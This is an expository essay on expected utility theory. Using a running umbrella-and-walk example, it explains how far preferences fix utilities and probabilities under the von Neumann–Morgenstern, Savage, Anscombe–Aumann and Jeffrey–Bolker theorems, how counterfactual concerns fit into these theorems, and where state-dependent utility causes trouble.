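# Expected utility when an agent cares about counterfactual or non-actual outcomes

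## What does an expected utility representation say?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It gives each possible result of a choice a number, its utility, which represents how strongly the person choosing prefers it to the alternatives. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each result, and the rule is to choose an option with the highest expected utility. Utility differs from money. In Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example, a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper may not. The sums and chances are the same for both men, so the sums must have different utilities for them.

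Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto came to doubt that utility numbers meant anything. If someone chooses tea over coffee, we learn that she likes tea better, but not how much better. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 proved theorems showing that preferences among gambles do carry information about how much more someone likes one thing than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version was simpler and became the foundation of the modern theory. The theorems leave open what the person cares about.

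People sometimes care about things that never happen. Someone who gambled on a risky career and failed may mind her position more because a safe career was open to her. An agent might even care about events in a world it knows is unreal. We need to be clear about what the theorems establish in the ordinary case before we can tell whether they still apply to such an agent, and whether its utilities then form a single measure that is valid across worlds.

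### A walk and an umbrella

The vocabulary here comes from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. She would rather not carry it in fine weather, but would rather carry it than get wet.

An outcome is what the walker ends up with, described in every respect that the model includes. Here there are three outcomes: she is dry with her hands free, dry but encumbered, or wet. A state of the world is a way things may turn out that she does not control and may be uncertain about, here rain or no rain. An act is an option, represented in the model as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. For example, "leave the umbrella" is the rule "wet if it rains, dry and free if it does not". A possible world is a complete way things are or might have been, and it includes more than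 a state does because it also includes what the walker chooses. Described this coarsely, the example has four possible worlds, one for each pairing of an act with a state.

Her preferences are her comparative judgements: which of two options she finds better, or that she finds them equally good. With a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome (in brackets), the problem looks like this:

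| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It stays fine (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (5) | dry but encumbered (5) |
| Leave the umbrella | wet (0) | dry and free (10) |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

Once we have probabilities for the weather, we can describe each act without mentioning the weather, as a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella becomes the lottery "dry and free with probability 0.4, wet with probability 0.6". Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with lotteries and took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage started from acts and states instead and derived both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences.

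### The axioms and the theorem

Write A ≽ B for "the agent finds A at least as good as B", and A ∼ B for "the agent finds them equally good". Write pA + (1−p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may be outcomes or further lotteries. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are these:

1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
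3. Independence: for any A, B and C and any probability p greater than 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
4. Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then there is a probability p such that B ∼ pA + (1−p)C.

A further background assumption is that the agent considers only the final chance of each outcome, so a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is as good as the simple lottery that gives each outcome the same overall chance. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this as a fifth axiom, called reduction.

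The completeness axiom holds almost automatically if preferences are dispositions to choose, since the agent has to pick something. It is less plausible if preferences are judgements, because an agent may have no judgement about how two options compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled without violating the other requirements.

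The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose the walker finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. If she starts with A, she should be willing to swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. She then has A again but less money, and she could repeat the same trades.

The continuity axiom rules out outcomes so bad that an agent would accept no chance of them, however small, for a modest gain. Many people say that death is such an outcome and that they would accept no risk of it for ten dollars. The same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, which carries a small risk of death. Some critics of the axiom may find this reply too easy, but it does show that it is hard to refuse such risks consistently.

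Most of the problems discussed later concern the independence axiom. Suppose the walker prefers being dry but encumbered to being wet, and compares two tickets that depend on a coin toss. Both leave her dry and free on tails. On heads, the first leaves her dry but encumbered and the second leaves her wet. Independence requires her to prefer the first ticket, because the tails prize is the same for both and so should not affect the comparison, whatever it is. The axiom looks compelling in the abstract, but many people violate it, without seeming irrational, in a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in 1953.

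Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that for any lotteries A and B

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B),

where EU(L) is the sum, over the outcomes of L, of each outcome's probability times its utility. Such a function is an expected utility representation of the preferences. It is unique except for the choice of a unit and a zero.

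### Building the numbers

The proof is constructive, and the walker's three outcomes are enough to illustrate it. We first assign any two numbers to her worst and best outcomes, with the larger number going to the best, say u(wet) = 0 and u(dry and free) = 1. We then need a number for the middle outcome, dry but encumbered.

We can compare the certainty of carrying the umbrella and staying dry with a ticket that leaves her dry and free with probability p and wet otherwise. She prefers the ticket when p is close to 1 and the umbrella when p is close to 0. By continuity, she finds the two equally good at some p in between. If this happens at p = 0.5, then with utility 1 for being dry and free and 0 for being wet, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Carrying the umbrella and staying dry must therefore have utility 0.5 as well. Multiplying all three utilities by ten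 gives the table above.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that an outcome outside the two endpoints can be measured by swapping roles, so that one of the endpoints is compared with a gamble that includes the new outcome. The walker might like being dry and free even better with a friend along. If she finds being dry and free alone exactly as good as an even chance of being dry and free with the friend or getting soaked, then 1 = 0.5 × u(with friend), and the new outcome has utility 2.

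The same numbers also work for lotteries more complicated than the ones used to find them. Suppose a lottery leaves her dry but encumbered with probability 0.5, dry and free with probability 0.3, and wet with probability 0.2. She finds being dry but encumbered as good as a fifty-fifty ticket between the best and worst outcomes, so by independence, replacing that prize with the ticket makes the lottery no better or worse. By reduction, the result is a simple lottery between best and worst in which the chance of the best is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.55, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Any lottery can be reduced in this way to a chance of the best outcome equal to the expectation of u, and she prefers the lottery for which that chance is larger.

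The middle number matters because a ranking alone does not settle what to do. A second walker might rank the three outcomes in the same order but find carrying the umbrella only as good as a one-in-three chance of being dry and free, and otherwise wet. Her utilities could then be 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, while leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. Both walkers have a 0.4 chance of the best outcome if they leave the umbrella, which is enough for the second walker, who needs a chance of at least a third, but not for the first, who needs at least 0.5.

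The procedure can also fail. Suppose an agent prefers being dry and free to being dry but encumbered, but prefers being dry but encumbered to every lottery between the other two outcomes, however favourable the odds. There is then no crossing point, so continuity fails and the procedure cannot be used to assign a utility to the middle outcome.

### What the representation leaves open about the agent

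The construction takes the walker's preferences as they are and finds numbers to fit. She doesn't need to have numbers in her head or do any averaging. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, contrasts two readings of the result. On the naive reading, which he thinks was perhaps dominant from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, people have degrees of belief and strengths of desire first, and the theory prescribes preferences based on these. On the orthodox reading, which he finds in Savage and Jeffrey, preferences come first, and utilities and probabilities are mathematical constructs built from them.

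Easwaran emphasizes an odd consequence of the orthodox reading. If having certain utilities just is having preferences that fit them, then "prefer what has the higher expected utility" is not advice. If an agent's preferences don't match the calculation, the calculation used numbers that were not the agent's utilities. The only remaining norm is that preferences should satisfy the axioms. Someone who also holds that u measures how strongly the agent desires things needs a further premise, which the theorem does not establish. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses such a premise when it argues from the axioms to the expected utility rule. It assumes that the function the theorem delivers is the agent's true utility function.

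We also can't infer an agent's motives from a representation. Jeremy Bentham and other classical utilitarians meant pleasure or happiness by "utility", but contemporary decision theorists usually mean only a measure of preference. A person who would rather give her money to charity than spend it on dinners can satisfy the axioms, and so can one who would die to save his child.

"Preference" can mean either what the agent would choose if she faced the options or how she ranks them now, given her present beliefs and desires. These can differ because being offered the options can change her beliefs. Suppose someone offered you a choice between peace in Syria and a lottery whose prizes are peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano. If you took the offer seriously, you would have to revise your beliefs a good deal, and your choice would reflect the revised beliefs. The theorem needs a ranking,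 and choices are sometimes misleading evidence about that ranking. The problem is mild for preferences about umbrellas and gets worse the less the options resemble things one person could give another.

### What may happen and what would have happened

Before she sets out, the walker does not know whether it will rain. Either state could be the actual one, and the calculation gives one a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4. In this sense expected utility theory has always dealt with more than one possible world, and it does not need to be extended for an agent who is merely unsure which world is actual.

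Now suppose that she leaves the umbrella and the day stays fine. She knows this, so her probability of rain is 0 and the outcome "wet" drops out of the average. Her walk was dry and free, with utility 10. She may still think about the soaking she would have had if it had rained, and feel that a pleasant walk by luck was not as good as a pleasant walk in safety. She is then concerned with a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if another state had obtained or she had chosen another option. This concern remains even though she is no longer uncertain about the weather.

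The concern can also affect the decision beforehand. While she is still at the door, she can suppose that the day will stay fine and ask how good the walk would then be, given what rain would have done to her. The table cannot record her answer. Suppose we add a third act, in which she pockets a raincoat so light that she never notices it, and is dry and free in either state. In the fine-weather column, leaving the umbrella and pocketing the raincoat have the same entry, "dry and free", with the same utility of 10, although rain would have soaked her only in the first case. If she values the two fine days differently, the entries as they stand misrepresent her values.

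*Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) opens with two cases in which how bad an outcome is depends on what could have happened instead. In the first, someone takes an exciting job with a substantial risk of unemployment, loses it, and finds unemployment worse because they had turned down a secure job. The relevant alternative is another option they could have chosen. In the second, a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it, and the patient who does not get it dies. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that most people find this less bad if a fair lottery decided who got the kidney, since the patient who died had at least had a chance. The relevant alternative is now another state, in which the draw went the other way, and nobody need feel regret.

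Possible worlds help distinguish the two attitudes because the same world can have two roles. A world in which it rains may be a candidate for the actual world, in which case it has a probability. It may also be the world that would be actual on the supposition that it rains, whether or not it does. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the troublesome cases all involve the second role, since what would have been the case still matters to the agent when she is sure that the supposition is false. Ordinary expected utility averages over candidates for the actual world, whereas an agent with counterfactual concerns evaluates each candidate together with what would have been the case instead.

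### Three things that "the same measure across worlds" can mean

An expected utility representation may mean that an outcome has the same value in every state. In the table, being dry but encumbered has utility 5 in the rain and 5 in fine weather. Decision theorists call such a utility function state-independent, and Savage made the corresponding condition on preferences one of his axioms. But a walker who feels foolish carrying an umbrella under a blue sky might value this outcome at 5 in the rain and only 3 in the sun. The lottery format hides the issue because two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities are the same lottery, whichever states the outcomes occur in.

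A different question is whether one scale serves all worlds, so that a gain in one can be compared with a loss in another. The nearest familiar problem is comparing utilities between people. Two people may rank three holidays and all the lotteries among them in the same way, yet in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a week in Cardiff may be a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other. Each person's preferences fix a scale for that person, but no preferences connect the two scales. The walker would present a similar problem if we had only her preferences among wet-day outcomes and, separately, her preferences among fine-day outcomes. Doubling both fine-day numbers in the table, to 10 and 20, would respect all of those preferences. But the expected utility of taking the umbrella would now be 7 and that of leaving it 8, so the recommendation would change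 from taking it to leaving it. Only preferences that run across the two states, such as her preference between the acts themselves, can determine how much an unneeded umbrella on a fine day counts against a soaking on a wet one.

Finally, the phrase may mean that value depends only on what actually happens. On this view, which Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism, two situations that agree in every actual respect are equally good, whatever would have happened otherwise. The walker who ranks a safe fine day above a lucky one rejects this view.

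An agent can accept one of these ideas and reject another. The walker who feels foolish in the sun lacks a state-independent utility for carrying an umbrella, but her utilities of 5 and 3 lie on a single scale, and she may well care only about the actual world. The walker who minds narrow escapes might give 10 to a safe fine day and 8 to a lucky one. She also has a single scale, but she rejects ethical actualism.

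Ethical actualism is also easy to confuse with separability, the requirement that the value of what happens in one state not depend on what would happen in another (for lotteries, this requirement takes the form of independence). Bradley and Stefánsson insist that the two differ. Suppose that on a fine day a walker values, for its own sake, the fact that she would have stayed dry had it rained, and gives this fact the same small value however the day went. She violates ethical actualism because she cares about something that never happened, but she satisfies separability because the values of the two states do not interact.

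## How far do preferences fix the utility numbers?

The walker's utilities for being wet, dry but encumbered, and dry and free were 0, 0.5 and 1, and multiplying them by ten did not change what she should do. Adding a constant makes no difference either. If we replace 0, 5 and 10 with 30, 40 and 50, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 40 and leaving it has 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38, so she still takes it. The rule used here, v = 2u + 30, is a positive affine transformation, which means it has the form v = a·u + b with a greater than 0. Every such rule turns one expected utility representation of her preferences into another, and any two representations of the same preferences are related by such a rule, so a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is said to be unique up to a positive affine transformation.

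### Why nothing else can change

One half of the claim is easy to prove. If v = a·u + b, then the expected value of v for any lottery is a times the expected value of u, plus b, because the probabilities add up to 1. Since a is positive, ranking lotteries by either expected value gives the same order.

For the other half, suppose that u and v both represent the walker's preferences. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, rescales both functions so that they give 0 to one option and 1 to a better one, and then shows that the rescaled functions agree everywhere. We can follow his proof with wet (W) and dry and free (F) as the two fixed points. Let X be an outcome between them. By continuity, there is a probability p at which she finds X exactly as good as the lottery pF + (1−p)W. There is only one such p, since independence makes her prefer a higher chance of F to a lower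 one. Both functions must give X the same value as this lottery, so

u(X) = p·u(F) + (1−p)·u(W) and v(X) = p·v(F) + (1−p)·v(W).

Solving each equation for p gives

(u(X) − u(W)) / (u(F) − u(W)) = p = (v(X) − v(W)) / (v(F) − v(W)).

Her preferences alone determine p, so p is the same for u and v. Rearranging, we get v(X) = a·u(X) + b, where a = (v(F) − v(W)) / (u(F) − u(W)) and b = v(W) − a·u(W). Neither a nor b depends on X, and a is positive because both functions assign F a higher number than W.

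For an outcome X outside the two fixed points, we make X one of the lottery's prizes and compare the lottery with a fixed point, as we did for the walk with a friend. If X is better than F and she finds F as good as qX + (1−q)W, both rescaled functions must give X the value 1/q. If X is worse than W and she finds W as good as rF + (1−r)X, both must give X the value −r/(1−r). The only case left is an agent who finds everything equally good. Every utility function for her is constant, so any two differ by a constant.

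### What survives a change of scale

Adding the walk with a friend, which came out twice as far above a soaking as the dry and free walk did, gives four outcomes on two scales:

| Outcome | u | v = 2u + 30 |
|---|---|---|
| wet | 0 | 30 |
| dry but encumbered | 5 | 40 |
| dry and free | 10 | 50 |
| dry and free, with a friend | 20 | 70 |

The two scales differ in both the levels of utility and their ratios. Being dry and free has twice the utility of being dry but encumbered on the first scale and 1.25 times on the second. The walk with a friend has more utility than the encumbered walk and the solitary free walk combined on the first scale (20 against 15), but less on the second (70 against 90). Her preferences among lotteries therefore cannot justify the claim that one outcome is twice as good as another, or that it is worth more than two others together. Sums with the same number of terms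 on each side do compare the same way on every scale, because b is then added the same number of times to each side.

Ratios of utility differences stay the same when the scale changes. The friend adds 10 to the utility of the free walk, and getting rid of the umbrella adds 5 to that of the encumbered one, so the ratio is 2. On the second scale the differences are 20 and 10, and the ratio is still 2, because subtraction removes b and division removes a. Temperature works the same way. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 15, and this is also true when the rises are measured in Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, as the Fahrenheit figures of 68 and 50 show.

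In the walker's case, the ratio also implies that she would give up a guaranteed free walk for a gamble between the walk with a friend and the encumbered walk whenever the chance of the friend exceeded one third. Strength of preference is a separate matter, and Fishburn covers it in its own chapter, where the data are direct comparisons of differences in preference.

### Unique among which functions?

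The walker's expected utility is 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. Squaring these gives 25 and 16. Squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so squared expected utility ranks every lottery over these outcomes correctly, even though it isn't a positive affine transformation of expected utility. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a lottery's squared expected utility is not the average of its prizes' squared utilities. The squared utilities of wet, encumbered and free are 0, 25 and 100. Averaging these would give 25 for taking the umbrella and 40 for leaving it, which would wrongly rank leaving it higher.

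Fishburn makes the general point that any order-preserving transformation of expected utility ranks the lotteries correctly, but only a positive affine one keeps the averaging formula. The theorem therefore shows that the utility function is unique, up to positive affine transformation, only among functions whose probability-weighted average ranks the options. If someone sees no reason to insist on averages, the theorem gives them no reason to take ratios of utility differences seriously.

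Uniqueness also depends on what the agent ranks. If the walker ranked only the three original outcomes, any three numbers that increase with her preference would represent her ranking. Suppose she would also take the umbrella when the chance of fine weather is 0.4. With wet at 0 and dry and free at 1, it follows only that being dry but encumbered has a utility above 0.4. Further comparisons narrow the range, and ranking the full set of lotteries narrows it to one number. Fishburn includes all the lotteries partly for mathematical convenience and partly because those with one or two prizes are useful for estimating utilities. He admits that some of the lotteries may correspond to no strategy the agent actually has.

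Gaps in the ranking also leave a range of possible utilities. Suppose a ticket gives the walker some chance of being dry and free, and otherwise leaves the walker wet. The walker prefers the umbrella if that chance is 0.4 or less, prefers the ticket if it is 0.6 or more, and has no view in between. If being wet has utility 0 and being dry and free has utility 1, no single utility for being dry but encumbered fits these preferences. We can instead use all the utility functions that give it a value from 0.4 to 0.6, and count one option as at least as good as another when every function in the family agrees. These functions are not rescalings of each other, because they agree on the two endpoints but differ in between. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, find that preferences with gaps have a representation of this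 kind only if they satisfy a continuity condition due to Israel Herstein and John Milnor. The condition is also sufficient when the space of options has countable dimension.

### How little the proof needs to know about outcomes

Herstein and Milnor had introduced that condition in 1953 as part of a more abstract version of the theorem. They replaced lotteries with what they called a mixture set. This is any collection of options with a mixing operation, which takes two options and a weight between 0 and 1 and returns another option in the collection. The operation has to meet three conditions:

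1. Giving all the weight to one option returns that option.
2. The order in which we name the two options makes no difference, so long as each keeps its weight.
3. Mixing P with Q at weight β, and then mixing the result with more Q at weight α, is the same as mixing P with Q at weight αβ.

Their axioms for preference, as Qin and Shubik (2015) restate them, are also sparse. The agent ranks all the options. Her preferences don't jump as the weights in a mixture change: if a mixture is at least as good as some option z at a series of weights approaching a limit, it is at least as good as z at the limit too, and the same holds for "at most as good". And if she finds x and z equally good, she finds a half-and-half mixture of x with any y as good as a half-and-half mixture of z with y. The mixture-space theorem is that such preferences have a utility function U with

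U(αx + (1−α)y) = α·U(x) + (1−α)·U(y),

and that U is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

Denti's lecture notes *Expected Utility* (2015) derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern representation from this in a few lines. Lotteries over a finite set of outcomes form a mixture set, and each lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The equation above then makes the utility of a lottery equal to the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of the sure outcomes, which is the expected utility formula.

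The proof doesn't depend on what an outcome contains, or require that everything in its description happens. The set of outcomes can include "a fine walk on a day when rain would have soaked her", provided that the walker can rank it and its mixtures with other outcomes. So an agent's concern for what did not happen does not by itself prevent her utility from being unique up to a positive affine transformation.

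Any difficulty more likely lies with the mixtures, since the theorem requires that every option can be mixed with every other. But *Measuring utility without mixing apples and oranges* (O'Callaghan 2016) obtains the same kind of utility representation when mixing is defined for only some of the options.

### When the probabilities come from preferences too

Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

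Broome (1990) describes the first step, a test for equal probability, in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. The agent compares two gambles over a pair of prizes that she does not find equally good. One gamble yields the better prize if E happens and the worse one if F happens, and the other swaps the prizes. If she finds the gambles equally good, she treats E and F as equally probable. One of Savage's axioms requires the test to give the same result for any such pair of prizes.

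Equally probable events can then be used to measure her other probabilities. The walker may regard all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses as equally probable. If she would rather bet on rain than on a set of 614 of these sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 615 than on rain, her probability of rain lies between 0.5996 and 0.6006. Longer runs of tosses narrow this range toward a single value. Once she has probabilities for the states, every act is a lottery, and the earlier argument fixes the utilities. Savage needs infinitely many states for this, though *Realism and representations in decision theory* notes similar results for finitely many.

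In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a shorter derivation of utility and probability from preferences. In their model, the prize that an act yields in a given state is itself a lottery with known probabilities, such as a spin of a roulette wheel. Mixing two acts state by state produces another act, so the acts form a mixture set and the mixture-space theorem applies. The walker's preferences among roulette lotteries fix the utilities of the prizes in the usual way. To find her probability of rain, we look for a roulette ticket that she considers exactly as good as a bet on rain for the same prize. If that ticket wins with probability 0.6, her probability of rain is 0.6. The theorem has the same uniqueness clause as Savage's, and it works with finitely many states. Both theorems also assume that utility is state-independent, and the next section explains why the probability is not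 unique without that assumption.

The probabilities, like the utilities, depend on the form of the representation. *Realism and representations in decision theory* considers replacing a probability p with 9p + 1, which turns the walker's 0.6 and 0.4 into 6.4 and 4.6. We then score each act by multiplying each state's new number by the utility of the outcome there, subtracting that utility, and adding the results across states. Taking the umbrella scores (32 − 5) + (23 − 5) = 45 and leaving it scores 0 + (46 − 10) = 36. These are nine times the expected utilities, so the ranking is unchanged. Hardly anyone would recommend such an ugly rule, but it fits the walker's preferences as well as expected utility does.

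### Jeffrey's looser clause

Savage's acts can attach any outcome to any state. Broome points out that if fine weather tomorrow is the prize for a coin landing heads, the agent has to imagine a coin toss that determines the weather.

Jeffrey's theory avoids such gambles. The agent ranks propositions, and each proposition has both a probability, P, and a desirability, Des, which is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probability given that it is true. In Broome's example, "I have a refreshing swim with friends" divides into a swim with cramp and a swim without. For propositions A and B that cannot both be true,

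Des(A or B) = (P(A)·Des(A) + P(B)·Des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The weights are always the agent's own probabilities, and nobody may stipulate different ones.

Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, supplied the mathematics for the representation theorem. The title fits, because desirability is a quotient: the product P·Des, which adds up over exclusive propositions, divided by P, which also adds up. Different pairs of additive quantities can have quotients that rank everything alike, and this makes the uniqueness clause looser. Set the desirability of the tautology, the proposition that is true however things turn out, at zero. On Broome's statement of the theorem, a second pair P′ and Des′ then represents the same preferences exactly when

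P′(X) = P(X)·(c·Des(X) + 1) and Des′(X) = a·Des(X) / (c·Des(X) + 1),

where a is positive and c is any number that keeps c·Des(X) + 1 above zero for every proposition X. With c = 0, only the unit of desirability changes. Any other permitted c changes the probabilities as well, unless the agent finds everything equally desirable.

To see this at work, divide the walker's day into three possibilities: she gets soaked, has an ordinary walk, or has a splendid one. Give them probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and desirabilities −1, 0 and 1, which average to zero as required. Taking a = 1 and c = 0.5 produces the second pair of columns:

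| Proposition | P | Des | P′ | Des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| splendid | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| ordinary or splendid | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| ordinary | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| soaked or splendid | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| soaked or ordinary | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
| soaked | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

Both desirability columns put the propositions in the same order, including the tie at zero. (In the theorem, every proposition can be divided into finer ones, and the formulas cover those too.) The walker's preferences fit one reading on which she thinks a soaking fairly likely and moderately bad, and another on which she thinks it half as likely and twice as bad. "Soaked or splendid" is an even gamble between −1 and 1 on the first reading and a one-to-three gamble between −2 and 0.67 on the second. Both gambles average to zero, so her ranking of "soaked or splendid" doesn't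 help us choose between the readings.

The transformation is not affine, because the step from ordinary to splendid is as large as the step from soaked to ordinary in the first desirability column but only a third as large in the second. The ratios of differences that von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries fixed are therefore now partly a matter of convention. Statements of the uniqueness clause are sometimes too strict about this. For example, a footnote in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes the Jeffrey–Bolker representation as unique up to a positive affine transformation of utility with a compensating rescaling of probability, but the general theorem allows a wider class of transformations.

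### Why unbounded desirabilities restore the affine clause

The forum post *probability is real and value is complex* represents the freedom in Jeffrey's theory with arrows in a plane. Each proposition is an arrow that goes P to the right and P·Des up, or down if Des is negative. The slope of the arrow is the desirability. When A and B exclude each other, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows. The post describes rotating the arrows. If the tautology stays at zero and the unit stays fixed, the change is a sideways shear, which moves each arrow's tip right or left by c times its height. In the example, the arrow for "splendid" moves right and the arrow for "soaked" moves left. The order of the slopes stays the same as long as no arrow reaches the vertical.

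An arrow that reaches the vertical has zero probability. With c = 1 in the example, "soaked" would get probability 0.25 × (−1 + 1) = 0, which is not allowed in the theory. So the range of desirabilities limits c. If there are propositions of arbitrarily low desirability, c cannot be positive. For example, at c = 0.01, a proposition with desirability −200 would have its probability multiplied by −1. Similarly, if there are propositions of arbitrarily high desirability, c cannot be negative. If desirability is unbounded in both directions, c must be 0, so the probabilities are fixed and desirability is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

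Unboundedness in only one direction matters much less. Broome notes that a desirability function unbounded only above, or only below, can always be transformed into a bounded one, so this kind of unboundedness need not mean that anything is extremely desirable or undesirable. Unboundedness in both directions cannot be transformed away and is a real feature of the preferences, but that feature is hard to describe in plain terms. The agent must have no best and no worst proposition, but Broome observes that this is not enough. Jeffrey gave a necessary and sufficient condition, which Broome finds hard to grasp intuitively.

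The same remedy wouldn't work in Savage's theory. If utilities had no upper bound, we could build a gamble with prizes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, at probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize would add at least 1 to the gamble's expected utility, making it infinite. Jeffrey's theory can allow unbounded desirabilities because in it we can't choose the prizes' probabilities.

The same restriction explains why his clause is looser. Broome reports Bolker and Jeffrey's own explanation that rival theories construct their numbers from a richer body of preferences. The walker's case would be settled if she also compared an ordinary walk with a gamble that has stipulated even odds of a soaked or a splendid walk. The first pair of functions makes the two equally good, while the second gives the gamble an average of −0.67 and puts it below the ordinary walk. If she finds them equally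 good, c must be 0. But to make the comparison, she has to imagine a device that decides how her walk will go, with odds that may differ from those she actually believes in. Bradley and Stefánsson's theory of counterfactual desirability rests on Bolker's theorem, so the looser clause applies to it too unless its desirabilities are unbounded in both directions.

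## Must an outcome have the same utility in every state of the world?

The walker who feels foolish under a blue sky gives "dry but encumbered" a utility of 5 in the rain and 3 in fine weather. We can still calculate her expected utilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, which is still higher than the 4 for leaving it. But her preferences violate Savage's axioms and those of Anscombe and Aumann. Their theorems rely on inferring an agent's probabilities from her bets, and if a prize can be worth more in one state than in another, she may bet on a state because she thinks it likely or because the prize would do her more good there.

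### Constant acts and the axioms that use them

Savage relies on constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. Taking the umbrella is a constant act in the original table, since it leaves the walker dry but encumbered whether or not it rains. Savage assumes that every outcome has a constant act and that the agent can rank all these acts. Some of them are strange, such as the constant act for "wet", which leaves the walker wet even when the sky is clear.

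The encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James* describes another problem with Savage's reliance on constant acts. Some consequences, such as risk, arise only because an act's outcome varies from state to state. A constant act carries no risk, so Savage can't treat risk as part of an outcome. James Joyce's later theorem drops constant acts and instead requires the agent's preferences to have a coherent extension.

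Two of Savage's axioms use constant acts to connect the states. Under his third axiom, an agent who prefers one constant act to another also prefers the first act's outcome to the second's within every non-null state. A state is null if she doesn't mind what she gets in it, and Savage's theorem gives such states probability zero. Under the fourth, which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes, as long as winning is better than losing.

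Anscombe and Aumann need only one axiom here because their prizes are lotteries. The axiom implies that the agent ranks roulette lotteries the same way in every state that isn't null.

### The same ranking and the same utility

The walker who feels foolish in the sun ranks the three outcomes the same way in both states: wet is worst, dry but encumbered is in the middle, and dry and free is best. So she satisfies Savage's third axiom. But suppose we offer her a ticket that leaves her dry and free with probability 0.4 and wet otherwise. The ticket has an expected utility of 4 in either state. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in the rain and 3 in the sun, so she prefers the umbrella in the rain and the ticket in the sun. Her ranking of lotteries therefore changes with the weather, which violates Anscombe and Aumann's axiom.

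Suppose a walker's utilities for the three outcomes are 0, 5 and 10 in the rain and 0, 10 and 20 in fine weather. The second set is a positive affine transformation of the first, so she ranks every lottery the same way in both states and violates none of the axioms. Yet getting rid of the umbrella is worth twice as much to her on a fine day. The axioms can rule out differences between states in the relative spacing of utilities, but not in their unit or zero.

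### The man whose wife is ill

Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, gave the best-known example, a man whose wife is gravely ill. Jacques Drèze later published their private correspondence. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls the man Mr. Smith and makes him a surgeon. Mrs. Smith faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets.

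Baccelli varies the utility money would have for Mr. Smith if his wife died. In every version, x dollars have utility x if she lives. Suppose first that he would become more cautious as a widower, so that x dollars would then have utility √x, and that he thinks she has a 0.5 probability of surviving the operation. We offer him a bet on her death or a bet on an event of probability 0.1 that can occur only if she lives. With a $100 prize, the bet on her death has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, and the other bet has 0.1 × 100 = 10. With a $9 prize, the expected utilities are 1.5 and 0.9. His preference between the bets reverses when the prize changes, which violates the fourth axiom, so we can't consistently infer from his bets which event he thinks is more likely.

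In another version, he would renounce worldly things if she died, and x dollars would then have utility −x. He would rather bet on an impossible event than on her death, because winning a bet on her death would make him worse off. On Savage's interpretation, this preference implies that he thinks the impossible event is more likely than her death. He satisfies the fourth axiom but violates the third.

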